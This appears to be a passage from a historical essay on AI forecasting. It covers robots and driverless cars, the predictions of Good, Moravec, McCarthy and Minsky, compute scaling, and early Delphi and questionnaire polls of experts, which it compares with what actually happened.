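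The explanation is plausible but has several problems. Language also evolved recently, so it should have been among the easier abilities for machines. Yet machines could name everyday objects in photographs by 2015, and they did not reliably pass for human in a five-minute conversation until 2025. Conversation may have been harder because it draws on older abilities, such as understanding objects and other people. But most reasoning draws on them too, so this defence makes the theory harder to test.

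An ability can also be old without being hard to build. Birds took millions of years to evolve flight, but engineers achieved it without copying them. The famous examples are selective. Chess and walking fit the pattern, but proving a deep theorem was hard for both people and computers, and nobody calls that a paradox. A fair test would take a large sample of tasks, estimate how old the ability behind each one is, and check whether machines mastered the newer abilities first.

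Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, has emphasised a different obstacle, the shortage of training data. Language models learn from text that was already on the internet, but there is no similar store of recordings of what hands feel and do when they fold a shirt. In 2025 he estimated that a person would need about 100,000 years to read the text used to train a large language model, and robots have nothing close to that much experience to learn from. If he is right, the difficulty has more to do with what people happened to record than with evolution, and it should shrink as companies collect more data or find ways to train robots with less.

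### Factories and warehouses

The first robots that employers paid for avoided the difficulty. General Motors installed one in New Jersey in 1961 to lift hot metal parts out of a casting machine. It repeated a fixed series of movements and could not see. The International Federation of Robotics, an industry body, counted about 4.66 million industrial robots at work in 2024, with 542,000 installed that year. Many now have cameras, but factories still usually bring each part to a known place, so the robot has little to work out. Lighthill would have put this kind of automation in category A.

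These robots have replaced workers on a measurable scale without anyone having to solve machine intelligence first. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo compared American regions between 1990 and 2007 and reported in 2020 that one more robot per thousand workers lowered the share of people in work by about 0.2 percentage points and wages by about 0.4 per cent.

Warehouses came next, and employers again changed the building to suit the machine. At Amazon, flat robots slide under shelves and carry them to a person, who picks out the goods. The robots travel in an area closed to most workers and find their way by markers on the floor. Amazon said in mid-2025 that it had deployed a million robots, compared with roughly 1.5 million employees. Picking a single item out of a crowded bin was the job it kept for people longest. In May 2025 it introduced Vulcan, a robot with a sense of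 touch. Amazon said Vulcan could handle about three-quarters of the kinds of item in its warehouses, and people handle the rest.

Amazon's workforce may still stop growing. The New York Times reported in October 2025 that, according to internal documents, the company's robotics team hoped to avoid more than 600,000 hires in the United States by 2033 while Amazon sold twice as many products. Amazon said the documents were incomplete and did not represent its overall hiring plans. If the team succeeds, robots will do work that people would otherwise have been hired to do, although nobody will have lost a job to a robot directly.

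### Driverless taxis

McCarthy's car took much longer than his memo suggested. In 2004 the Pentagon's research agency offered a prize for a vehicle that could drive itself about 140 miles across the Mojave Desert, and the best covered just over seven. Five vehicles finished a similar course the following year, led by a car from Stanford. But a desert track with no other traffic is far simpler than a city street, and Waymo, which began as a project at Google, did not open a driverless taxi service to the general public until October 2020, in Phoenix, Arizona.

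By February 2026 Waymo was giving more than 400,000 paid rides a week in six American metropolitan areas, after giving about 15 million during 2025. If a full-time driver completes 80 rides a week, 400,000 rides would take 5,000 drivers. Some of the passengers would otherwise have walked, taken a bus or driven themselves, so fewer than 5,000 people will have lost work. Baidu, the largest Chinese operator, reported 250,000 fully driverless rides a week in October 2025.

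Waymo reported that, over 127 million miles up to September 2025, its cars had 91 per cent fewer crashes causing serious injury than it would expect from human drivers on the same kinds of road. The company produced these figures itself, but a journal had already published a peer-reviewed analysis by Waymo's researchers of the first 57 million miles, with similar results. 127 million miles is too short a distance to settle whether the cars cause fewer deaths. Americans suffer about 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles, so human drivers would be expected to be involved in only one or two over that distance.

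The cars still make mistakes that a careful driver would not. In December 2025 Waymo recalled its software after cars in Austin repeatedly drove past stopped school buses. Later that month, many of its cars in San Francisco came to a halt when a power cut put out the traffic lights.

Waymo's service meets a good part of McCarthy's description. A passenger chooses a destination and a driverless car takes them there. But Waymo compares its cars with ordinary drivers, not the best ones, and McCarthy asked for more than that. Waymo also maps each city in detail beforehand, and someone still has to drive outside the mapped areas. A car can request advice from remote staff when its software can't resolve a situation.

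### Homes and humanoid robots

Driving is easier than housework in that a car only has to control its direction and speed and avoid contact with other things. A robot that clears a table has to handle every object on it, and each needs a different grip. A family kitchen is a good example of the rough and varied surroundings in which Simon, in 1960, expected people to keep an advantage.

The most successful household robot so far, the Roomba vacuum cleaner, does not grip things. It cleans the floor, but its owner still has to pick up objects such as socks. The Roomba was introduced in 2002 and has had millions of customers, although its maker, iRobot, filed for bankruptcy in December 2025 after losing sales to cheaper rivals.

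Newer robots learn to use their hands from people. An operator guides the robot's arms through a task many times, and a neural network learns to predict the next movement from the camera images and a written instruction. Programmers don't have to write out the sequence of movements, as they did for Freddy. In April 2025 Physical Intelligence, a company in San Francisco, showed a robot trained this way tidying kitchens and bedrooms in houses it had not seen before. The demonstration was impressive, but some of the attempts failed, and a customer would want to know how often the robot breaks things.

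Paid work for humanoid robots, which have two arms and roughly human proportions, has mostly been simple and repetitive. By November 2025, Agility Robotics' Digit had moved more than 100,000 plastic crates at a warehouse in Georgia. That month a rival, Figure, reported on a trial at BMW's factory in South Carolina, where its robots had loaded more than 90,000 metal parts in about 1,250 hours, or about 72 an hour. The robots placed the parts in a frame, where ordinary fixed robots welded them. Both counts come from the robots' makers, and neither is evidence that the work cost less than a person's wages.

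The research firm Omdia estimated that companies shipped about 13,000 humanoid robots in 2025. Many went to laboratories, exhibitions and other companies that were collecting data. In September 2025, Rodney Brooks, a co-founder of iRobot, argued that such robots would not become good with their hands by learning mainly from videos of people, because videos don't record touch. He may be wrong, since manufacturers are also adding touch sensors, but their public results so far have been much better for carrying and walking than for fine finger work.

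In October 2025, 1X began taking orders for NEO, a humanoid household robot priced at $20,000 or $499 a month, with deliveries promised for 2026. When a Wall Street Journal reporter tried it before the launch, it took about five minutes to put three things in a dishwasher, and a person in another room was controlling it through a headset. The company planned to offer customers remote operators for chores the robot had not yet learned, so a household using them would still be paying for a person's work, though that person would not have to be in the house.

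## Dates for a machine with general intelligence: Good, Minsky, McCarthy and Moravec

Some early researchers tried to predict when a machine would be able to do every kind of intellectual work. Irving John Good and Hans Moravec compared computers with the brain and asked when computers would match it. John McCarthy believed that existing computers were already powerful enough and that researchers lacked the ideas to use them properly. Nobody can predict the arrival of new ideas by extending a trend, as engineers can with transistor prices, so when McCarthy gave dates at all, he gave very wide ranges.

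### Good's dates

Good was a British mathematician who had worked with Turing on breaking German naval codes. He lectured at IBM in December 1958, and in the printed version, *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959), he guessed that "a really useful" artificial brain would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by 1½. This gives a range of about 13 to 30 years, or 1972 to 1989. He made this guess on the assumption that somebody would develop such a brain within 100 years, which he thought more likely than not.

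His main reason for doubt was that the human cortex has billions of nerve cells. But he expected electronic parts to be perhaps a million times as fast as nerve cells within ten years, and he thought engineers could choose among designs more intelligently than evolution had. He also thought they might copy the structure of the brain without understanding it. They could connect a large network of artificial nerve cells partly at random and then train it, which would let them avoid solving some design problems.

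Good then argued that a capable enough machine, costing perhaps $100 million, could design a better one. An "explosion" would follow, and people would no longer need to work. He thought this might lead to Utopia or to the extermination of the human race. He also expected little warning, because he thought no mechanical brain would be really useful until it was nearly able to start the explosion. He was wrong about that, since banks were using neural networks to read cheques in the 1990s, and those networks could not design anything.

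In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) explained how a machine might reach general intelligence. A baby is the product of billions of years of evolution, but its ancestors had human form for only about a million of them. He concluded that the main problem was to match the latent intelligence of a small lizard, an animal "totally unable to play draughts". A machine with a baby's intelligence would cost many times more, because a baby has a bigger brain, but he expected no new obstacle. A "baby Newton" would cost only a small percentage more than an ordinary baby. People would educate this machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and more economical one.

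He guessed that all this would happen in 1978, at a cost of about $500 million, give or take a factor of ten.

Good judged difficulty by how long evolution took, as Moravec later did when explaining his paradox, but an ability that evolved slowly may still be easy to build. Good's argument also fits badly with his own date. If matching a lizard was most of the work, and no machine could do that in 1962, then 16 years was a short time for the whole programme. In 1979 Moravec's cart still needed about five hours to cross a room of chairs, which a lizard can do in seconds.

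Good's costs were even less certain than his dates. His figure for 1978 works out to about 5 cents for each of the 10 billion nerve cells he counted in the cortex. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he allowed $10 for each cell, or $100 billion in total, 200 times the figure for 1978. He doubted that anyone would provide more than about £100 million, and joked that even this might be hard to raise "without first building the machine".

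By then Good had named it the ultraintelligent machine and defined it as one that would far surpass the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. This is a much higher standard than human-level intelligence. B. V. Bowden had said on television that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since it is easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good agreed that a machine of ordinary ability would be uneconomical, but thought that doubling the cost would probably make it ultraintelligent.

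In *Some future social repercussions of computers*, Good (1970) still expected such a machine within a few decades and proposed an association to deal with its dangers. Muehlhauser quotes Good's date from that year as "c. 1994 ± 10".

| Year | What Good forecast | His date |
|---|---|---|
| 1959 | A really useful artificial brain | 1972 to 1989, centred on 1979 |
| 1962 | A machine that designs better machines | 1978 |
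| 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine | More likely than not by 2000 |
| 1970 | An ultraintelligent machine | 1984 to 2004, centred on 1994 |

Over 11 years, Good pushed his central date back by 15 years, though he was not forecasting quite the same thing each time. All four dates have passed without an ultraintelligent machine. He was also too optimistic about hardware. In 1965 he said large computers would "surely" reach a billion pulses a second by 1980, but the Cray-1, a leading supercomputer of the late 1970s, ran at 80 million. Ordinary desktop chips reached a billion in 2000.

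### Moravec's estimate

Moravec began to consider the question while working on a robot. In the early 1970s, the computer at Stanford was far too slow to process pictures from the robot's camera as they arrived, and seeing is only part of what a brain does. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), he recalls calculating that the brain performs about a trillion switching operations a second. The computers available to AI researchers had performed about a million a second for 20 years.

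Moravec thought money could close that gap. By 1974 a whole processor fitted on one chip, and a million of these chips linked together might do a trillion operations a second. He estimated that an effort like the Apollo Moon programme could build this machine in about ten years for a few billion dollars. In 1978, in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, he again said that engineers could close the millionfold gap in ten years, and that machines equivalent to humans might follow in the next decade.

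No such programme began, so for his 1988 book *Mind Children* he asked when the necessary power would become cheap. He also replaced his rough count of switching operations with a calculation based on the retina, the layer of nerve cells at the back of the eye. Biologists understood the retina better than any other large circuit in the nervous system, and robot-vision programs did a similar job. In a chapter he posted later, *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, he gave these steps:

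1. About a million nerve fibres leave the retina, and each one signals an edge or a movement in its own patch of the image.
2. The retina processes about ten images a second, which makes 10 million detections a second.
3. A robot-vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes a billion instructions a second.

Finally, Moravec scaled his estimate for the retina up to the whole brain. In 1988 he based the scaling on the number of nerve cells, multiplying by about 10,000 to get 10 trillion operations a second. In *The Universal Robot*, he compared the retina to one Cray 2, a leading supercomputer of the 1980s, and the brain to ten thousand of them.

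Moravec then extrapolated the falling price of computing and concluded that a $10,000 computer would do 10 trillion operations a second by about 2020 or 2030. A simplified calculation gives nearly the same dates. If $10,000 bought a million operations a second in 1985, matching the brain would take ten million times as many, or just over 23 doublings. Doubling every 18 months gives a date of 2020, and doubling every two years gives 2031.

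An error in the brain estimate makes little difference to the date. In the 1990s Moravec scaled up by volume instead, because nerve cells in the brain tend to be larger than those in the retina. The brain has about 100,000 times the volume of the retina, so his estimate rose tenfold, to 100 trillion. That increase takes only 3.3 more doublings, or five years at 18 months each. Computing had also begun to get cheaper faster, and according to *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, the power available for a given price was doubling every year in the 1990s. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), Moravec therefore still expected cheap machines with enough power in the 2020s.

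In 2020 Joseph Carlsmith reviewed the main methods of estimating the brain's computing power for Open Philanthropy. He thought that 10¹⁵ operations a second would probably be enough to match the brain, with plausible values from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. His central figure is a hundred times Moravec's 1988 estimate, which would make Moravec's date about ten years later.

### The hardware that arrived

Moravec's forecasts of computing power were much better than Good's.

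| When Moravec made the forecast | Operations a second | Machine and date | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 1 trillion | An Apollo-scale project, about ten years | Nobody paid for it |
| Late 1970s | 1 trillion | A supercomputer, about 20 years, given the effort spent in weapons laboratories | One passed this speed in December 1996 |
| Mid-1980s | 10 trillion | A $10,000 computer, 2020 or 2030 | By 2017 a $700 graphics card could do it |
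| Late 1990s | 100 trillion | A $1,000 computer, about 2030 | In 2025 a graphics card with a list price of $2,000 could do it |

The 1996 machine was at Sandia National Laboratories, which used it to simulate nuclear weapons. Graphics cards reach these speeds only when they do the same calculation on many numbers at once, but neural networks consist mostly of such calculations. Moravec was slightly pessimistic about the $10,000 computer and roughly right about the $1,000 one.

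Enough computing power did not by itself produce an intelligent machine. Moravec reports that in 2004 Virginia Tech linked 1,100 Macintosh computers for about $6 million and measured their combined speed at more than 10 trillion operations a second. By his 1988 estimate, that was enough to match a human brain, but nobody had a program that would have made the computers behave like one.

Moravec could reply that roboticists weren't allowed to use such machines. In his 1998 paper he argued that AI improves at the rate at which its researchers get faster hardware. The economist Robin Hanson questioned this in a discussion published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (1998). Hanson wrote that if progress depended on the power of the typical researcher's computer, it would make sense to fire most of the researchers and give the rest supercomputers. He meant this as an objection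 to Moravec's argument, but AI companies have since partly done this by concentrating huge amounts of computing power in a few projects.

Moravec's estimate also left out the computation needed for learning. He calculated what it takes to run an adult brain, but a machine that starts out knowing nothing must first be trained. At 100 trillion operations a second, a brain would perform about 6 × 10²² operations in its first 20 years. OpenAI used about five times as many to train GPT-3 in 2020 and, by Epoch AI's estimate, about 300 times as many to train GPT-4, released in 2023. Neither model could do everything a 20-year-old can. A forecaster who relied on Moravec's figure for running a brain would therefore have expected capable language models too early, even with the right learning method.

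### McCarthy's and Shannon's missing ideas

McCarthy was Moravec's adviser at Stanford and disagreed with him about computing power. In May 1967 he told Maguire and Arnold that "the problem isn't the computers' doing things slowly, but doing them at all". If researchers ever needed more speed, he said, they would build a computer that did many things at once. Moravec recalls McCarthy writing in many essays that existing computers were sufficient.

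In his 1973 memo, *The Present Scientific Situation in Artificial Intelligence*, he was confident that machines would eventually do every intellectual task that people can, and do it faster and more reliably. But he wrote that nobody understood intelligence well enough to plan a development programme with a good chance of producing it by a specific time. He compared the difficulty to that of designing, from DNA, an artificial animal that would have chosen properties and breed true.

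McCarthy thought theory had made disappointingly slow progress, though no slower than genetics before the discovery of the structure of DNA. He blamed wrong ideas about method. He wanted researchers to work out what a machine needs to know about the world, and how to express it, before they worked out how to search for solutions. He admitted he had not persuaded many of them.

McCarthy's best-known forecast, which Muehlhauser found in a 1977 article, was that AI would take "five to 500 years". McCarthy said that it needed "conceptual breakthroughs", and that the right recipe was "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", with the Einsteins first.

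Good's 1959 guess was 20 years, multiplied or divided by 1½. McCarthy's 1977 guess, written the same way, was 50 years, multiplied or divided by 10. His range runs from 1982 to 2477, and its middle is 2027, though he didn't single out that year. A forecast that wide is nearly impossible to prove wrong and little help to anyone planning a career or a budget, but it described what anyone knew in 1977 more accurately than a range as narrow as Good's would have.

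Claude Shannon also expressed doubts at a panel discussion in 1961. He pointed out that a single wrong connection usually causes errors in a computer, while a brain keeps working with many damaged parts. He also noted that a computer mostly does one small operation at a time, while a brain does a great many at once. He thought recognising patterns or translating might need a computer that worked naturally with "patterns, concepts, and vague similarities". He expected engineers to have small enough components within ten years, but thought it would be harder to work out how to organise them, which might require "very penetrating insights".

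Shannon made a similar point in 1963 about networks modelled on the brain. Even with ten billion artificial nerve cells, he wrote, researchers would not know how to connect them. He expected no spectacular results from this approach for a decade or two without a breakthrough in brain science. Good proposed connecting the cells partly at random and relying on training for the rest. He was largely right about training, but researchers had to find a training method that works in large networks and an arrangement of connections that suits it, so Shannon was right that the approach needed new ideas.

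### What Minsky said, and what *Life* printed

Marvin Minsky was more hopeful than McCarthy and made two forecasts in the 1960s. In 1961, when he was 33, he said that "within our lifetime machines may surpass us in general intelligence", and that he believed Simon and his colleagues agreed. Because he said "may", no outcome could strictly prove him wrong, but he died in January 2016 without seeing it happen.

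In 1967 Minsky went further, writing that he was convinced that within a generation "few compartments of intellect will remain outside the machine's realm" and that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved". If a generation is 25 to 30 years, the deadline fell between 1992 and 1997. The forecast failed, because machines then still translated badly and could not name ordinary objects in photographs or hold a conversation.

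Minsky also thought better programs might achieve a lot on old machines. At the 1961 panel discussion, he said an IBM 704 with more memory could still possibly be as intelligent as a person in fairly broad areas, although he doubted it. He offered to bet that a properly programmed 704 could read printed letters faster than a human. John Pierce, who later chaired the ALPAC committee, asked how long he would have to wait and whether he would live that long. According to a comparison Muehlhauser cites, a 2015 smartphone was 2.9 million times faster than a 704.

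The most quoted forecast is much bolder than either of these. In a *Life* magazine article about the robot Shakey, published on 20 November 1970, Brad Darrach wrote that Minsky had told him "with quiet certitude" that a machine with "the general intelligence of an average human being" would exist in three to eight years. It would read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics, tell a joke and have a fight. Within months of starting to educate itself, it would be a genius. Darrach added that other researchers thought this might be wishful and commonly asked for 15 years.

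According to the historian Pamela McCorduck, Minsky wrote a long rebuttal. In an interview published in 1997, he said that Darrach had made the quotation up. Minsky said he had really agreed with McCarthy that it would take "from four to four hundred years". Muehlhauser could trace Minsky's use of that line only as far back as 1981, so it is weak evidence of what he thought in 1970.

The article's errors are a better reason for doubt. Darrach spelled the robot's name "Shaky" throughout and called Alan Turing "Ronald". He claimed that Shakey, with the right equipment, could travel about the Moon for months without instructions from Earth, although the robot could barely get down a straight corridor. Bertram Raphael, who worked on the robot and spent a lot of time with Darrach, said that the laboratory was changing computers during the visit and never demonstrated anything, but Darrach described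 seeing Shakey hurry from office to office. Raphael also said that many of the quotations were imaginary or out of context.

Minsky may still have said it, since a careless reporter can get a quotation right. But the quotation doesn't fit what he wrote that year, when he and Papert told ARPA that their programs were hardly a match for a small child in understanding what people want. It would be odd to write that and also expect a machine that could play office politics by 1978. The 1967 statement is a safer source for his optimism, because he wrote it himself and never disowned it. The "15 years" that Darrach attributed to other researchers deserves no more trust than the rest of his article.

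There is less evidence against a similar claim about McCarthy, but the evidence for it is also second-hand. In *Mind Children*, Moravec wrote that when McCarthy founded his Stanford laboratory in 1963, he aimed to build a fully intelligent machine within ten years, a goal Moravec called "then-plausible". Moravec arrived at the laboratory in the 1970s and was writing 25 years after its founding. McCarthy said in 2006 that AI had turned out "harder than we thought", which suggests that he had once been more optimistic. Muehlhauser guesses that McCarthy began with expectations like Simon's and Minsky's. That seems likely, but a 1963 grant proposal that named the goal and the date would be much better evidence.

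### Computing power and ideas since 2012

The neural network that won the 2012 ImageNet contest is a useful case for comparing the two views. Its basic design and training method dated from the 1980s. Krizhevsky and his colleagues improved on them, but they also had ImageNet's photographs and two graphics cards made for video games. By Epoch AI's estimates, training GPT-4 took about 40 million times as much computation as training that network.

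The falling price of chips accounts for only a small part of this. If the computing power available at a given price doubles every two to two and a half years, it grows about 20 to 40 times in a little over a decade. Most of the rest came from companies buying far more chips and running them for longer. They eventually spent money on the scale Moravec had wanted in 1974.

Algorithms improved too. In 2020 Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI calculated that matching the 2012 winner took 44 times less computation in 2019 than it had in 2012.

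The two kinds of progress multiply, so the credit each gets depends on how many factors of ten it contributes. Suppose companies use 1,000 times as much computation, and better algorithms make each calculation ten times as effective. The combined gain is 10,000-fold, or four factors of ten. Computation contributes three of them, so it gets 75 per cent of the credit.

In 2024 Anson Ho and colleagues made a more elaborate estimate for language models, using results published between 2012 and 2023. They found that the computation needed to predict text equally well halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. They attributed 60 to 95 per cent of the improvement in performance to more computation and the rest to algorithms.

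These shares favour Good and Moravec, but they depend on treating computation and algorithms as separate. Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT tested that assumption in 2025 by measuring how much computation the main innovations saved. On small models, the innovations could account for less than a hundredfold gain in efficiency, while the earlier estimate implied a 22,000-fold gain. Most of the difference came from the transformer, a network design introduced in 2017. Its advantage over the older design grew as models got larger, so a researcher with a small computer would have had much less reason to prefer it.

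This is a problem for McCarthy's advice to get the Einsteins first, because his computers were far too slow to test such an idea. A small language model with a billion adjustable numbers needs about 2 billion operations to produce each word, which would take roughly half an hour at a million operations a second. McCarthy could have accepted that, since the machine would still have worked, only slowly. But training the model on a trillion words would have taken about 190 million years. There may be a program that needs far less computation and would have run well on his computer, as he believed, but nobody has found one.

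More computing power would not have made the symbolic programs of the 1960s succeed either. Without pruning, a chess program on a computer 100 million times faster can look only about five single moves further ahead. Extra power helps only when a method can use it well. Good came closest to describing such a method in 1965, when he expected the first ultraintelligent machine to use a very large artificial neural network, taught partly by reward and punishment and skilled in ordinary language. He also thought its artificial neurons might communicate by tiny radio transmitters, which neural networks have not needed.

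The estimates for 2012 to 2023 are based on how well models predict text. This is useful evidence about language, but a machine with general intelligence would also have to learn an unfamiliar job and retain what it learned. If learning this way requires another idea as important as the transformer, measurements of past progress can't show when somebody will have it.

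## What the polls of 1964 to 1973 found

Good and Minsky published dates for a machine with general intelligence, but Muehlhauser found that the vast majority of early AI publications don't mention when to expect one, so the famous optimists may not have been typical of their field. In 1961 Shannon described a chart on which a mathematician friend, Ed Moore, had placed scientists who worked with computers. The chart ran from those who saw a computer as a glorified slide rule, at the far right, to those who believed that computers were already close to thinking, at the far left. Moore had put Shannon "a little left of center".

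The chart was one man's impression of his colleagues. Three polls published between 1964 and 1973, two of them Delphi studies, are better evidence because their organisers asked people what they expected.

### How a Delphi study works

A Delphi study is a poll of experts in several anonymous rounds. After each round, the experts see a summary of the group's answers and may revise their own. The method began at RAND in the late 1940s as a way for experts to learn from one another without meeting. In a meeting, a persuasive speaker can win people over with a bad argument, and few people like to take back what they have said in public.

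Gordon and Helmer (1964), in *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*, used the Delphi method to ask about the next fifty years. They approached about 150 people for six panels, on subjects from automation to war, and 82 answered at least one questionnaire. RAND employed 35 of the 82 and used another seven as consultants. Each panel received four questionnaires about two months apart, and an average of 14 or 15 people returned each one.

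The panel on scientific breakthroughs began by suggesting inventions, which the organisers reduced to a list of 49. In the second round, the experts estimated how likely each invention was to arrive in each of several periods. From these, the organisers worked out the year by which each expert gave each invention an even chance of having arrived. They reported the median, which is the middle answer, and the quartiles, which enclose the middle half of the answers. The table shows the results for two inventions in the remaining rounds, with the quartiles in brackets.

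| Questionnaire | Chemical control of hereditary defects | Widely accepted drugs that change personality |
|---|---|---|
| Second | 1993 (1982–2033) | 2050 (1984–2050) |
| Third | 2000 (1989–2015) | 2000 (1980–2033) |
| Fourth | 2000 (1990–2010) | 1983 (1980–2000) |

The answers moved closer together, which is the purpose of the method. But the median estimate for the drugs also moved 67 years in about four months, and no discovery in pharmacology explains that. The organisers had reworded the question between rounds, and some panel members had changed. Gordon and Helmer admitted that they could only guess at the cause.

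Their procedure also made agreement look stronger than it was. In the third round they announced the majority view and asked only the people who disagreed to give reasons, so agreeing took less work. The panel had not agreed on 39 of the inventions, and they dropped 22 of these. Even a consensus could be very loose. For reliable weather forecasts, the panel agreed on "not within 5 but within 35 years". *Delphi Critique*, a later book, compared the method with professional standards for opinion questionnaires and found it fell well short.

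### What RAND's panel expected of automation

The automation panel judged 25 developments, which Gordon and Helmer listed by median predicted date. Translation with correct grammar came tenth, machine interpretation of medical symptoms fourteenth, and widespread robot services sixteenth. The robots were to collect refuse, inspect sewers and serve as "household slaves". A machine that would score above 150 on standard intelligence tests came eighteenth. The report's description of the world in 1984 includes automatic translators, and its description of 2000 adds robots for menial work and machines with high IQs.

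All these dates were too early. Machine translations became reliably grammatical only with the neural systems of the mid-2010s, about thirty years later than predicted. Robot vacuum cleaners such as the Roomba still do far less than a household servant.

The intelligence-test forecast was unusually precise. The machine had to answer questions printed in English, possibly with diagrams, whether or not it understood them. In 2023 the psychologist Eka Roivainen gave ChatGPT most of the verbal part of a standard adult test and estimated its verbal IQ at 155. That meets the forecast's figure for questions in words, but not for questions with diagrams. ChatGPT could not answer when he asked for the first name of the father of Sebastian's children, a question that a person with that score would be unlikely to miss. Passing the panel's test was therefore weaker evidence of general ability than the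 panel probably supposed.

RAND's experts were too optimistic about some things, but they underestimated population growth. Bauman, in *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?*, notes that they expected the world's population to reach 8 billion by 2100, and it had already reached 7.8 billion when she wrote. The science panel also gave a date for breeding intelligent apes or whales to do low-grade labour, which it expected to happen later than a direct link between a person's brain and a computer.

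The automation panel expected the automation of office work and services to displace a quarter of the workforce at the time, before machines could produce grammatical translations. Almost all the panelists thought unemployment from automation was a very serious problem. A third expected social upheaval, while the majority thought suitable measures would prevent severe disruption.

The panel then rated ten such measures. It favoured creating new kinds of jobs and retraining people who had lost theirs. It gave the lowest ratings to laws protecting household and service jobs from automation, which it considered almost useless, undesirable and unlikely. In general, the panel thought the measures it liked were also the most effective and the most likely to happen. This pattern suggests that hope influenced the forecasts, although good measures may well attract support anyway.

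The office forecast is hard to score because "displacement" could mean that people lose their jobs or only that their tasks change. The number of clerical workers in the United States nearly doubled between 1960 and 1980. Computers took over a great deal of bookkeeping and record-keeping during those years, but employers found more for clerks to do.

Gordon and Helmer had recruited experts on automation, many of them through RAND. Their results don't show what AI researchers in particular believed.

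### Lake Como and Michie's questionnaire

Donald Michie polled people closer to the field. In June 1972 he gathered ten men, himself included, at a villa on Lake Como in Italy to discuss the social effects of machine intelligence. The Rockefeller Foundation paid for the meeting. According to *The ‘artificial intelligentsia’ and its discontents* (Powell, 2023), the group included John McCarthy and researchers from IBM, Xerox and Mitsubishi. The only member outside computing was Lord Balfour of Burleigh, a director of the Bank of Scotland. The villa's director wrote that the group badly needed social anthropologists, political scientists and philosophers, yet he classed Jean Hayes Michie, a psychologist who was there, with the participants' wives.

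Michie's 1971 plan dealt only with threats, including job losses, but by the time of the meeting the agenda also covered benefits. Powell suggests that Michie was protecting his research funding, since he knew that the Lighthill report was coming. The group still discussed serious dangers, such as people losing control of systems they couldn't understand, "political megalomaniacs" using intelligent machines, and cut-throat competition between countries. It then signed a cautious statement that committed nobody to further work.

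Powell calls it disingenuous of the group to claim that it was too early to speculate. That is a little harsh, because making a forecast is consistent with thinking it too early to act on it. Her case is stronger against McCarthy, who thought it too early to speculate about harm but was confident that AI would help people understand the consequences of different policies.

On the first day and again on the last, Michie gave the participants a questionnaire. He asked them to place two events on a scale from five to fifty years: computers with "intelligence approximating that of adult humans" and "significant industrial spin-off". Sixty-seven British and American computer scientists working in or near the field later answered the same questionnaire, and 63 of them gave a date for adult human intelligence. Michie published the results in 1973.

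| Years from 1972 | Answers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 0% |
| 10 | 1 | 2% |
| 20 | 16 | 25% |
| 50 | 20 | 32% |
| More than 50 | 26 | 41% |

The median answer is 50 years, or 2022. But Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, points out that with so few options, someone who expected 35 years might have rounded up to 50. Muehlhauser treats the 50-year answers as covering everything from 20 to 50 years. If the estimates of the 20 people who gave that answer were spread evenly over that range, the median would fall to about 42 years, or 2014.

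On either reading, most of these researchers were far more cautious than Simon, who in 1960 had allowed only twenty years. But a sizeable minority, 17 of the 63 (27 per cent), chose twenty years or less, so AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* overstates the result when it says that almost all of them expected to wait more than twenty years.

Those 17 were wrong by 1992, and so were the 20 who chose fifty years by 2022, when no machine could do every intellectual task that an ordinary adult can. Only the 26 who chose more than fifty years can still be right.

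The questionnaire also asked about the risk that intelligent machines would eventually take over human affairs. AI Impacts reports that about half of those who replied called the risk negligible, most of the rest called it substantial, and a few called it overwhelming. Most of the computer scientists thought that success would improve human intellectual and cultural life rather than let it decline.

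Michie published little about how the 67 respondents came to take part, so nobody can say how well they represented their field. The date also matters, because by 1972 researchers had seen translation funding collapse and the deadline pass for Simon's 1957 prediction of a computer chess champion. A similar poll in 1957 might have shown that many researchers shared Simon's confidence, but nobody took one.

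### The products expected in 1973

People may judge a particular product differently from how they judge a machine with adult intelligence. In *Forecasting and assessing the impact of artificial intelligence on society*, Firschein, Fischler and colleagues (1973) wrote that machines were "still remote" from human thought but asked about products that might arrive much sooner.

They began with a workshop near San Francisco, where engineers advised an imaginary company, International Artificial Intelligence Products, Inc., which had hired some of the best researchers and had to choose what to make. Of the 21 products on its list, the engineers thought 13 were feasible and likely to be available within 15 years. They were probably too easily convinced, since one of the 13 was a machine with the brain and visual system of an animal.

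Forty-one AI experts then took part in a three-round Delphi study. The same four researchers described the results in *Intelligent machines are on the way* (IEEE Spectrum, 1974), which gives the dates by which the experts expected prototypes.

| Product | Prototype expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| System that identifies people by voice, fingerprint or face | Late 1970s | Roughly on time for fingerprints. Faces took until the 2010s |
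| Industrial robot that sees what it handles | About 1980 | On time. By 1981 General Motors had camera-guided robots sorting castings |
| Automatic diagnostician that takes data directly from patients | About 1980 | Partly. By 1979 a Stanford program, MYCIN, chose drugs for meningitis about as well as specialists, but doctors had to type in the data |
| Order taker that handles spoken questions | About 1980 | Late. Telephone systems with limited vocabularies spread in the 1990s. In 2024 McDonald's ended a trial at about 100 drive-throughs |
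| Game player that can be taught a new game as a person would be | By 1980 | Partly, in 2017. AlphaZero mastered three games, but by playing itself millions of times |
| Tutor close to the level of a human teacher | Early 1980s | Late. In a Harvard trial published in 2025, physics students learned more from a chatbot tutor than in class |
| Typewriter that takes dictation at normal speed as accurately as a typist | Mid-1980s | About thirty years late. In 2016 Microsoft reported matching professional transcribers on recorded telephone calls |

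The experts' forecasts were most accurate for products whose builders could control the conditions. A factory can put castings on a plain conveyor belt, and a police officer can press a suspect's finger flat on a card. Their forecasts were least accurate for products that had to handle ordinary speech or whatever a pupil might ask.

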